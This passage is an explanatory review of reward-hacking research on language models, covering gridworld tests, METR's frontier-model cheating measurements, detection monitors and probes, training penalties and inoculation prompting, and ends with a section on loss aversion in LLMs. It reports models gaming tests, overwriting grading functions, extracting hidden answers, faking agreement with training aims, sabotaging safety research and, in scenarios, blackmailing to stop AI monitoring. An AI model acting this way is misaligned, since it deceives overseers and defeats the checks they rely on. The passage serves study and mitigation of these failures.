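A model might miss a goal only because nobody told it what the goal was. To test this, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, and its observed reward rose from −19.94 to 6.82. They conclude that the prompt isn't the main problem, because the Thinking model still did much better (48.42) without being told the goal.

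The objection is stronger than the paper suggests. Adding one sentence that stated the goal closed 31 points of the 57-point gap between the two models. Before that change, the Instruct model's observed reward was also very low, so the model was doing badly on both measures rather than gaming the reward. The test covered one model in one environment, and in that case the missing goal explains about half of the shortfall.

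### A good score for the wrong reason

Qwen3-235B-Thinking got the best hidden score in Safe Interruptibility, 41.27. When the researchers read its trajectories, they found that it had mistaken the interruption tile, marked "I", for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the tile, and after the shutdown it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". The score alone is therefore not good evidence that the model accepts being switched off.

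The hidden score measures whether the agent resists interruption, and this agent didn't resist. But a different symbol on the tile might have changed its behaviour completely. Like the reward, a second measure is a proxy for what designers want, so they have to read a sample of what the system did, including the runs that scored well.

### What happened when the researchers trained on the observed reward

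Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the environments. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom on both measures.

In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward rose sharply. The hidden score ended near 0 for the two smaller models. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden, and the largest model reached about 40 and 25. In Boat Race, models of every size learned the two-cell loop. (The largest model's runs in these two environments stopped before training had fully settled.)

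The researchers write that optimising the reward fails to improve hidden performance, but their figures show the hidden score rising. It started at −50 or below in Absent Supervisor and between −23 and −29 in Boat Race. The models probably gained basic competence, such as reaching the goal at all, while they learned the shortcut. A designer waiting for the hidden score to fall would therefore have missed the problem.

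IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games with built-in loopholes. In one, the models graded their own answers and faced only occasional audits, and they learned to claim they were right regardless of the truth. Real improvements often appeared alongside the exploits and hid them. The IBM team counted exploits separately from task performance, which catches cases where both rise.

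### Lock-in

Çağatan and Zhao explain the shortcuts as a failure of exploration. A traditional reinforcement learning agent starts out moving mostly at random, so it tries many strategies. A language model can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward. That first strategy beats the more erratic attempts in its group, so the update strengthens it, and the model settles on it before trying anything safer. The researchers used groups of only four attempts, so a safer route would rarely appear.

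They tried several remedies:

- Crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes made no difference, since the model still never tried the better route.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two didn't help.
- A small bonus for entropy had no visible effect, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.
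- Larger models learned the same shortcuts.

Lock-in is a plausible explanation for Boat Race, although laps and the loop earn nearly the same reward, so even a model that discovered laps would have had little incentive to choose them. Lock-in fits Absent Supervisor less well. With no supervisor present, the short route earns more observed reward than the safe one, so better exploration wouldn't help, because a model that had explored every route would still choose the short one. The largest model's observed reward was close to the estimated maximum of 40, which suggests that it had learned the behaviour that earns the most reward.

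Training went wrong in another way in Island Navigation, where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water and loses 1 point per move. The smaller models learned to walk into the water because, as with the crashing robot, dying quickly lost fewer points than a long, unsuccessful search. The low scores and the trajectories revealed the problem. Comparing two measures couldn't have, because the environment has only one. The largest model learned to reach the goal in one run but not in others. Distributional Shift was the clear success, with training improving models of every size the researchers tried.

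### Cheating in tests of frontier models

The gridworld models are small or no longer current, but newer systems also game their tests, which has started to make their abilities harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that the model completes half the time. METR counted the model as cheating when it exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task prohibited. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

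| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

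The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had found in any public model with its usual set-up. METR took some comfort from this because the cheating was fairly overt and OpenAI's own monitoring had caught similar behaviour, so more dangerous tendencies would probably have shown up too. METR would worry more about a future model that cheated much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

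METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. This is a reason not to assume that progress on automatically checked tasks carries over to work that people have to judge, though it isn't evidence of cheating.

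*CheatBench* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, measures cheating directly by planting opportunities to cheat in ten categories of task, including coding, mathematical research and office work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. The article also links the benchmark to recent security incidents in which agents broke rules to meet their evaluation objectives.

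In software engineering, *CheatBench* counts a task as positive if the model cheats in any recorded attempt. A model that cheated on 10% of attempts would score 41% if it had five attempts at each task. The overall figure averages this score with those from other categories, one of which uses a different kind of score. The figures IT Brew calls probabilities therefore don't give the chance that a model will cheat on a given job.

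The security company Gray Swan found lower rates in most cases. In its tests, the rate of reward hacking was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Astra's result comes from 25 scenarios, which cover few kinds of loophole. Since 0.8% of 25 is a fifth of one scenario, Gray Swan must have run each scenario several times or given partial scores. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

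Both projects found that Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Gemini or Grok models, so the difference is probably real. The exact rates depend on the test. Opus 5.5's rate was 11% in one and 4.1% in the other, and METR notes that the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. *CheatBench* also warns that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities the benchmark's designers planted. A developer who wants to know how often a model will cheat at a particular job needs to plant loopholes in that job.

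### Signs that come before the hacking

A hidden measure starts to fall only after the model has learned to hack, so Beigi and colleagues looked for an earlier sign. At regular points in training, they showed their coding model a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. They asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why the tests might accept a wrong program. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5.

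The model could judge correctness from about step 27, predict whether the tests would pass from about step 47, and explain the loophole from about step 103. Sustained hacking, which the researchers define as a hacking rate of at least 25% in two consecutive checks, began at about step 164.

The warning score is the share of these programs on which the model got at least 4 for all three answers. It passed 35% about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. It also added information beyond the current hacking rate. Among checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5%, the rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with a low warning score and 37% for those with a high one.

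Asking the model directly about loopholes worked better than reading the reasoning it produced during training. About a third of the loopholes it could explain when asked didn't appear in that reasoning.

However, a model can have a high warning score without hacking. When the researchers switched a hacking model to a reward based on the complete tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its warning score stayed at about 73%. The model could still fool the old tests, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps after they restored the old reward. The score therefore measures what a model could do if the reward allowed it. This helps a designer who suspects a loophole, but it would raise a false alarm about a model whose reward is sound. The evidence is also limited to coding tasks with three loopholes that the researchers knew about in advance.

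Beigi and colleagues found matching signals in the model's internal activity a few training steps before its answers changed. But they took the patterns to look for from a checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had taken over. Someone training a new model wouldn't have such a checkpoint yet and would need patterns from an earlier run.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to detect reward hacking while the model is generating a response. Signs of hacking often appeared in the activations before they appeared in the final output, so a monitor could in principle stop the response partway through. The experiments used only one reward-hacking benchmark and a few model families.

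### Predicting hacking before training starts

A designer may also want to know which training set-up is likely to lead to hacking before starting a run. How often the model hacks at the start is a poor guide. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, using models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It defines the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach onset.

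Two common training choices made hacking start earlier. One was sampling more responses per problem, which gives the model more chances to find a rare hack. If a hack has a 1% chance of appearing in each response, a group of 16 contains one about 15% of the time and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. More exploration, the remedy Çağatan and Zhao were looking for, can therefore lead to earlier hacking when the reward has a loophole.

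The other was putting easy problems first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for the end, when the model has already discovered hacks and few honest solutions are available as alternatives.

They also built a simulator that tracks the probability of a correct response, a hack or something else for each problem. It simulates responses and updates these probabilities using effects learned from real runs, including how much a hack on one problem encourages hacks on others. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the typical onset of hacking for eight set-ups of the larger model with a relative error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict five more gave an error of 23.5%, because onset varies so much from run to run.

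The researchers then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the same problems. In real training, hacking took over almost twice as late on average as it did with four ordinary orderings, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before that point. The simulator needs example runs on the same pool of problems and a detector that can recognise the hacks, so it can't predict the effect of a loophole nobody has noticed. Reordering the problems gives the designer more useful training steps but leaves the loophole open, so the designer still has to stop training before hacking takes over or fix the reward.

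## Penalising reward hacking once it is found

The most reliable way to stop a reward hack is to close the loophole, for example by running the tests where the model can't edit them. But designers can't fix a preference reward model the way they would fix a test script, and a large collection of coding tasks may contain loopholes nobody has found. In these cases, designers may have to keep the faulty reward and change what the model learns from it.

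### Penalising flagged responses or removing them

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares several ways of penalising reward hacking once it is found. In the paper's coding environment, the model can write its own version of the function that grades its code, and the grader then runs that version. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can replace it.

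The first round of these experiments, in 2025, trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. A program that passed its tests earned 3 points, and correctly formatted code earned another 0.5. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. It discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps it hacked about 79% of the test problems. In another 14% of responses, it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the grading function.

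The researchers used a monitor to flag hacks, then either penalised the flagged responses or removed them from the update, which they call *screening*. A large enough penalty makes a hack less likely, while screening neither reinforces nor discourages it.

The researchers could simulate a perfect monitor because they had the real test results. With this monitor, hacking stayed at about 0% under penalties and 0.9% under screening, although they had expected screening to eliminate it. The remaining hacks probably arose because some correct programs also replaced the grading function. The researchers didn't count these programs as hacks, so the programs kept their full reward, and the habit of replacing the function could spread to wrong programs.

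### Monitors that make mistakes

The researchers then simulated a 90% accurate monitor by flipping one label in ten at random. With penalties, the hacking rate averaged 15% across only three runs, and just one of them had learned to hack.

In that run, the penalty was too small. It removed the 3 points for passing from nine hacks in ten, so a hack earned on average:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

A failed program earned only 0.5, so hacking still gave a higher average reward on problems that the model couldn't solve. A penalty of about 3.33 would have made the two rewards equal. The researchers suggest 4, which would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but a larger penalty also does more damage when the monitor wrongly flags an honest program.

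A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, gave better results despite being less accurate. It classified only 80% of responses correctly during training, but hacking ended at 0% in all three runs with penalties. Accuracy counts both missed hacks and false alarms, so it doesn't measure how many hacks a monitor catches. For example, a language model used as a judge was right only about half the time, but it flagged roughly 85–95% of hacks, and penalties based on its verdicts gave some protection.

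False alarms make it harder for the model to learn the task. Penalising a program that doesn't hack discourages everything in it, whereas screening only discards it. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). But screening was less reliable at preventing hacking, which exceeded 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. In one of those four screening runs, the monitor removed more than half of the responses, so the few hacks it missed had more influence on the update.

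A later study did not reproduce the probe's perfect record. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each condition ten times for 400 steps, and most runs with probe or judge penalties still ended in hacking. The probes' training data probably explains much of the difference, since the earlier probe had learned from hacks in the same kind of environment, while the new one had learned from other datasets. When the team trained a probe on responses from three runs that had hacked and repeated those runs with it in place, none hacked. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, though it became less reliable during them.

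A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its usefulness. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had scored at least as high. The simulated monitors made random errors, whereas a real monitor can consistently miss one kind of hack. Judges that scored about equally before training also had different effects. The trained model solved 19.4% of the test problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. The result with Qwen3 235B was only slightly better than no training.

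Wong and colleagues also varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct program. Small penalties didn't reduce hacking, but larger ones did. When they scaled the largest penalty by the monitor's score, however, 40% of runs ended with a model that wrote hardly any correct programs.

The researchers then tried a better set-up on two other tasks. In a medical chat, the model earned half the usual reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In a biography task, it could raise its score by adding more facts, even false ones. They used a stronger judge, made it flag more responses and replaced some hard prompts with easier ones. Hacking fell by about 23 percentage points in the medical chat and 86 in the biographies, compared with training without a monitor. Screening with a probe worked almost as well in the medical chat, but reduced hacking by only 9 points in the biographies,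 where the probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged.

### Making honest success more common

Training reinforces a hack less when more of the other responses in its group are correct, because the hack's reward is compared with the group's average. Wong and colleagues tested this by training models without a monitor on problems of different difficulty. All ten runs ended in hacking when the model could initially solve 20% of the problems. When it could initially solve 49%, six runs did, and hacking started about 70 steps later.

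Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, tested the same idea by limiting how many correct responses could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking took over. In the first ten steps, their models tried to rewrite the tests and mostly failed. The models then made honest attempts until about step 25, when they returned to hacking with a simpler method that worked. So a fall in hacking early in training may not last.

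*SimHack* found that putting easy problems first leads to earlier hacking, but that ordering leaves the hard problems for the end. Wong and colleagues instead replaced some hard problems with easier ones throughout, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

Even a partial penalty can work when honest success is common. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but can also edit the problem or the tests. A successful hack originally earned 1, the same as a correct solution, and the researchers subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a hack. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, with the largest working best, and honest success kept improving. With a penalty of 0.75, a hack still earns 0.25, which is more than a failure earns, but this is below the average of the other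 responses once more than a quarter of them are correct.

Khalifa and colleagues got an even better result by removing hacks from the training examples before reinforcement learning began. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first learned from 15,599 solutions written by another model, about 1.2% of which were hacks. After reinforcement learning, it hacked 96% of the time, although the same model didn't learn to hack without those examples. When the researchers removed the hacks, hacking stayed near zero and honest success reached about 78%, the highest of any remedy they tried. This method requires a reliable check of every example, but each example needs to be checked only once.

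### Penalties that change during training

So far, the designer has known what the hack looks like. A preference reward model may favour dozens of habits that nobody has listed, so Baldo and colleagues developed Dynalize, which looks for them during training. The reward for a response is:

reward = preference score − w × (number of listed habits in the response)

The penalty weight w is 0.5. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and looks for bad habits in those that scored above their group's average. It ignores habits found only in low-scoring responses, because training is already discouraging them. A new penalty requires evidence from at least two groups, and another check rejects it if an existing penalty covers the same habit. At most one penalty is added to the list each time. A smaller model then checks every response against the list. A penalty is removed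 when no sampled response triggers it, and it can be restored if the habit reappears.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write counselling replies, then tested it in conversations with simulated patients. Another language model scored the conversations from 1 to 6. Over the last 50 of the 200 training steps, the model averaged 3.84 with Dynalize and 3.39 with the preference score alone. The best checkpoints scored 3.92 and 3.69, so stopping early would have recovered only part of the difference. Creative writing also improved, from 56.0 to 60.8 out of 100.

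Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it grew in the same way until the list of penalties included one that explicitly covered the habit. Opening most replies with "Okay" makes the counsellor sound formulaic, even though any one such reply is harmless.

Some rare habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalised. Three common ones persisted at low rates until the end of training:

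- telling patients what they had realised before they had said so themselves
- asking several questions at once
- opening with filler

A habit may persist despite a penalty because the penalty acts only in groups where the habit appears, and there are fewer of these as the habit becomes rarer. It can also persist if the preference model adds more than 0.5 to the score for it, because that increase is larger than the penalty.

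The researchers also tried to repair the preference model by adding about 15,000 pairs of responses that showed the listed habits to its original 30,000 pairs. They then used the updated preference model to train a new counselling model. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, but most of the habits behind the new decline were different, so a complete list for one preference model would have been out of date for the next.

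Dynalize did better than the preference score alone in two further counselling comparisons. In one, the model trained on longer exchanges with a simulated patient, and the other used the retrained preference model. Dynalize was tested on creative writing in only one comparison. Three language models rated the counselling replies as better with Dynalize, but no clinicians rated them. The proposer's judgement also matters. For example, it wrote a penalty for prefacing an observation with a disclaimer such as "tell me if this misses the mark", which some therapists might consider good practice.

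Habits also spread to the model's reasoning, even though the preference model never scored it. In the creative-writing run without penalties, the share of reasoning texts that named the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%. However, penalising a model's written reasoning can change what it writes there more than how it behaves, according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025).

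### Penalties based on the model's internal activity

Wu and Tang's *Advantage Modification* method penalises responses according to the model's internal activity. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about code, in which one sentence describes taking a shortcut and the other describes doing the task properly. The average difference in the model's activity between the two gives a "shortcut direction", and they score each response by how strongly the model's activity points in that direction.

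Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a response's shortcut score exceeds its group's average. Responses at or below the average receive no penalty. For the others, the researchers tested two formulas:

Additive: new reward = reward − w × z

Multiplicative: new reward = reward × (1 − w × S(z))

S(z) rises from 0.5 when z is 0 towards 1 when z is large. In their coding task, a successful hack earns 3.5 and a failed program that compiles earns 0.5. These are the new rewards for a hack with z = 1:

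| Formula | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Multiplicative | 0.94 | −1.62 |

Only the multiplicative penalty with a weight of 2 gives the hack a lower score than an ordinary failure. The experiments fit this calculation. Without a penalty, the 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini ended up hacking 99.9% of the test problems. The additive penalty with a weight of 2 reduced this to 64.8%. The multiplicative penalty reduced it to 84.0% with a weight of 1 and 24.9% with a weight of 2. With the loophole removed for testing, the model trained with the multiplicative penalty at a weight of 2 solved 12.0% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a model trained without the loophole.

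Wu and Tang write that they measure activity at the last token of the prompt. Every response in a group would then get the same score, and none would be penalised, which suggests a mistake in the description.

Despite its name, the method changes the rewards before calculating the advantages, so the penalty cancels out when every response in a group is a hack. Subtracting 1 from each advantage instead would give all of these responses an advantage of −1 and make them less likely. The lost probability could still go to another kind of hack, because nothing in the update would direct it towards an honest solution.

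### Limiting the direction of weight updates

Another approach doesn't require a monitor. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict which changes training can make to the weights. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and find the 1, 5 or 10 strongest directions in which its weights change. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. If the only trusted direction were east, an update of three steps east and four north would become three steps east. (The method also gives more weight to directions that were stronger in the clean training.)

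The idea came from comparing a clean training run with one in which the model learned to hack. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of the weight changes stayed fairly stable in the clean run, with an average similarity of about 0.8. In the hacking run, the similarity was about 0.2 lower.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a loophole in the prompt. The table gives the true reward, which they measured without the loophole. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

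| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.000 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularisation, which worked well in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, only delayed the collapse here. The restricted runs kept nearly all of their gains. But ordinary training also peaked at 0.505, so most of the benefit came from preventing the later decline. A designer with a hidden measure of true performance could have achieved almost the same result by stopping training before the decline.

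Using more directions lets the model learn more but weakens the protection. The method could also block a useful skill if learning it requires weight changes that the clean examples didn't produce. Deng and colleagues describe their study as preliminary, and it covers one model and one kind of loophole.

### How learning to hack can affect other tasks

Hacking learned on one task can appear on another. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems they hadn't used in training. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for a related coding model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had cheated in the arithmetic game by overriding the tests, but on HumanEval the models copied expected answers into their code. Penalising hacks during training on the game reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's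 share of cheating solutions on HumanEval from 38% to as little as 15%.

Hacking on code may also lead to misconduct unrelated to code, which is more worrying. The main reference for this is Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to exploit coding tasks also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and faked agreement with their training aims. Researchers call this kind of spread *emergent misalignment*.

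Learning to cheat on some tasks can lead a model to misbehave in other ways because the same weights produce its behaviour on every task. The text that a model learns from before reinforcement learning probably links cheating with dishonesty and other misconduct. An update that makes cheating more likely may therefore also strengthen those behaviours, even though they were not rewarded.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, described possible hacks in the prompt, and trained the model for 24 steps. They then put it in invented situations unrelated to the coding problems. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor AI models. In another, it could falsely accuse a colleague of breaking financial rules. Misconduct rose as the models learned to hack, but not in runs where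 they never learned.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to keep a model that learns to hack from also learning other misconduct. During training, the developer states in the prompt that hacking is acceptable on this task, for instance because passing the tests is the only goal. The developer removes this statement before using the model.

This might work for either of two reasons, or both. One is that hacking isn't misconduct when the prompt permits it, so rewarding it doesn't strengthen other kinds of misconduct. The other, which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) sets out, is that the model learns to hack in response to an unusual prompt that it won't see in normal use.

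In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models trained with inoculation prompts still learned to hack, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never hacked. Jose and Stastny also cite the Anthropic study, in which inoculation was the most reliable of the remedies tested. But they note that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they used for a replication.

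Inoculation is less dependable at stopping the hacking itself. In the 2025 experiments with Qwen3-4B, some models rarely hacked once the inoculation prompt was gone, while others hacked almost all the time. The prompt that gave the best protection also reduced coding performance the most. Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation nearly eliminated hacking after they removed the prompt, but the rate at which models solved tasks honestly fell early in training and recovered only partly. Penalties preserved that rate better than inoculation did.

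Jose and Stastny also tested whether a developer could inoculate a model in advance, without changing the prompts used in later training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as helping developers find faults. The model then spoke more favourably about hacking, defended this view in debates and judged its own hacks more kindly.

After it learned to hack, however, this model behaved worse than one that hadn't seen the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Part of the difference predated reinforcement learning, because the documents had already made blackmail more common in the monitoring scenario.

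However, documents could create a new association. After the researchers trained Llama on texts that linked hacking with judging actions by their consequences, learning to hack made its answers to ethical questions more consequentialist. The researchers suggest that the documents were too weak to override the existing link between hacking and misconduct. Asking a model whether it considers hacking acceptable is therefore a poor test of inoculation. A developer has to train the model on a task it can hack, then check its behaviour in other situations.

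## Testing for human-like loss aversion

Many people would turn down a coin toss that pays £11 for heads and costs £10 for tails, even though they would gain 50p on average. Psychologists and economists attribute this to *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If language models had the same tendency, a penalty of 1 would affect them more than a reward of 1, and the answer thresholds calculated so far would be too low.

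### Prospect theory

Loss aversion is part of *prospect theory*, which describes how people choose between risky options. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the theory in 1979 and extended it in 1992. In this theory, people judge an outcome by how far it falls above or below a *reference point*, such as what they already have or expect to get. A £500 bonus is a gain to someone who expected nothing but a loss to someone who expected £800.

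A *value function* then converts gains and losses into subjective value:

Gain of x: x^α

Loss of x: −λ × x^α

Here λ is the loss-aversion coefficient, and an α below 1 means that each extra pound matters less than the one before. In their 1992 study, Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median α of 0.88 and a median λ of 2.25. With those numbers, a gain of £100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of £100 a value of about −129.

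People also act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. A common formula for this *probability weighting* is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.7, a 5% chance counts as 11% and a 95% chance as 86%. With γ = 1, there is no distortion.

### Estimating λ from gambles

Suppose a coin toss wins G or loses L, and refusing it changes nothing. Ignoring the curve in the value function, the gamble is worth ½G − ½λL, which is zero when G = λL. Someone who starts to accept when the gain is twice the loss therefore weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2). *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) applies this to language models by finding the line of gains and losses along which a model accepts half the time. Its Qwen3 "thinking" models had a λ of about 1, meaning no loss aversion.

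The gambles need to cover a wide range of ratios of loss to gain. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) pairs each gain with ten possible losses, from 0.2 to 2 times its size. A model that maximises its average winnings would accept 65% of these gambles, counting a tie as half, while a model with a λ of 2.25 would accept only 20%.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) use a simpler method in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They fix the gain at $6 and raise the loss a dollar at a time. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, λ lies between 6/5 and 6/4, and they take the midpoint, 1.35. This measure is coarse. A model with no loss aversion would be indifferent at a loss of $6, so it gets 1.10 if it refuses that gamble and 0.93 if it accepts it. Estimates between 0.93 and 1.10 therefore aren't evidence of loss aversion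 or its opposite.

Larger studies fit a formula to many choices at once:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ × (value of gamble − value of sure option)))

The number μ describes how consistently the choices follow the values. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) describes two problems with estimating λ. If both options are losses, λ multiplies both values, so the formula can't separate it from μ. The choices can also be too consistent to determine λ. In a stock-trading version of the test, some models always refused a gamble whose gain equalled its loss, and any λ slightly above 1 would reproduce that. Marks and Vollberg therefore don't interpret λ when the formula predicts 98% or more of a model's choices.

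### How loss-averse are people?

Comparing models with people requires a human benchmark, and researchers disagree about its value. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.96 (95% interval 1.82 to 2.10). Two earlier meta-analyses found lower values, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). One estimated 1.31 from 17 studies of financial lotteries, and the other estimated 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model, from 33 studies of consumer brand choice.

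In 2025, Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the data of Brown and colleagues. When they kept only lotteries whose gains and losses were the same size and didn't appear in a fixed order, the mean λ was 1.07, which was not significantly different from 1. (Yechiam also co-wrote the imitation study described below.)

The design of the gambles explains at least part of the disagreement. Walasek and Stewart found loss aversion when gains went up to $40 and losses up to $20, but not when both had the same range. *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists a 2022 study that used the original method and reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion. In five further studies with 2,001 participants, the same researchers presented equal gains and losses in random order and found no loss aversion for small amounts.

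Other parts of prospect theory are better supported. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, summarised 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that, on average, people become less sensitive to further changes as amounts grow. But a model with a λ of 1.2 is much less loss-averse than people if the human benchmark is 1.96, and slightly more loss-averse if it is 1.07.

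### How loss-averse are language models?

Marks and Vollberg asked nine chat models to choose between a coin toss and a sure amount, with stakes of £0.20 to £12. They simulated 30 participants per model, each making 90 choices. The table gives λ from the gambles that mixed a gain with a loss, and the fit of prospect theory to all the choices. A fit of 1 would be perfect, and a fit of 0 is no better than assuming the model accepts every gamble with the same probability.

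| Model | λ | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | −0.13 |

The highest and lowest values of λ belong to the two models that the theory fits worst, so they are probably weak evidence of how those models treat losses. The other seven values are between 1.03 and 1.19.

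Prospect theory still described the choices of eight of the nine models better than its rivals did, even after a correction for its extra parameters, but this doesn't mean that those models were loss-averse. The five models at the top of the table accepted at least 94% of the gambles whose average payoff was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of those whose average payoff was lower. When the two were equal, most models took the sure amount. Prospect theory can represent that preference, while a formula based only on average payoff can't. Because every gamble was a coin toss, the study couldn't test probability weighting.

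Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how good or bad each outcome would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. Eight of the nine models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. When the two models they studied most closely rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, this difference vanished in one and reversed in the other. Marks and Vollberg don't treat the ratings as evidence of feelings, and they found no reliable sign that the ratings helped to explain the models' choices.

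In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs on a set of lotteries that had given a λ of 2.63 in people, and got far less consistent values. They considered a fit reliable if it was at least 0.10 and the predicted probabilities were off by no more than 0.20 on average.

| Model | λ | Fit | Average error | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 | No |
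| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.16 | Yes |
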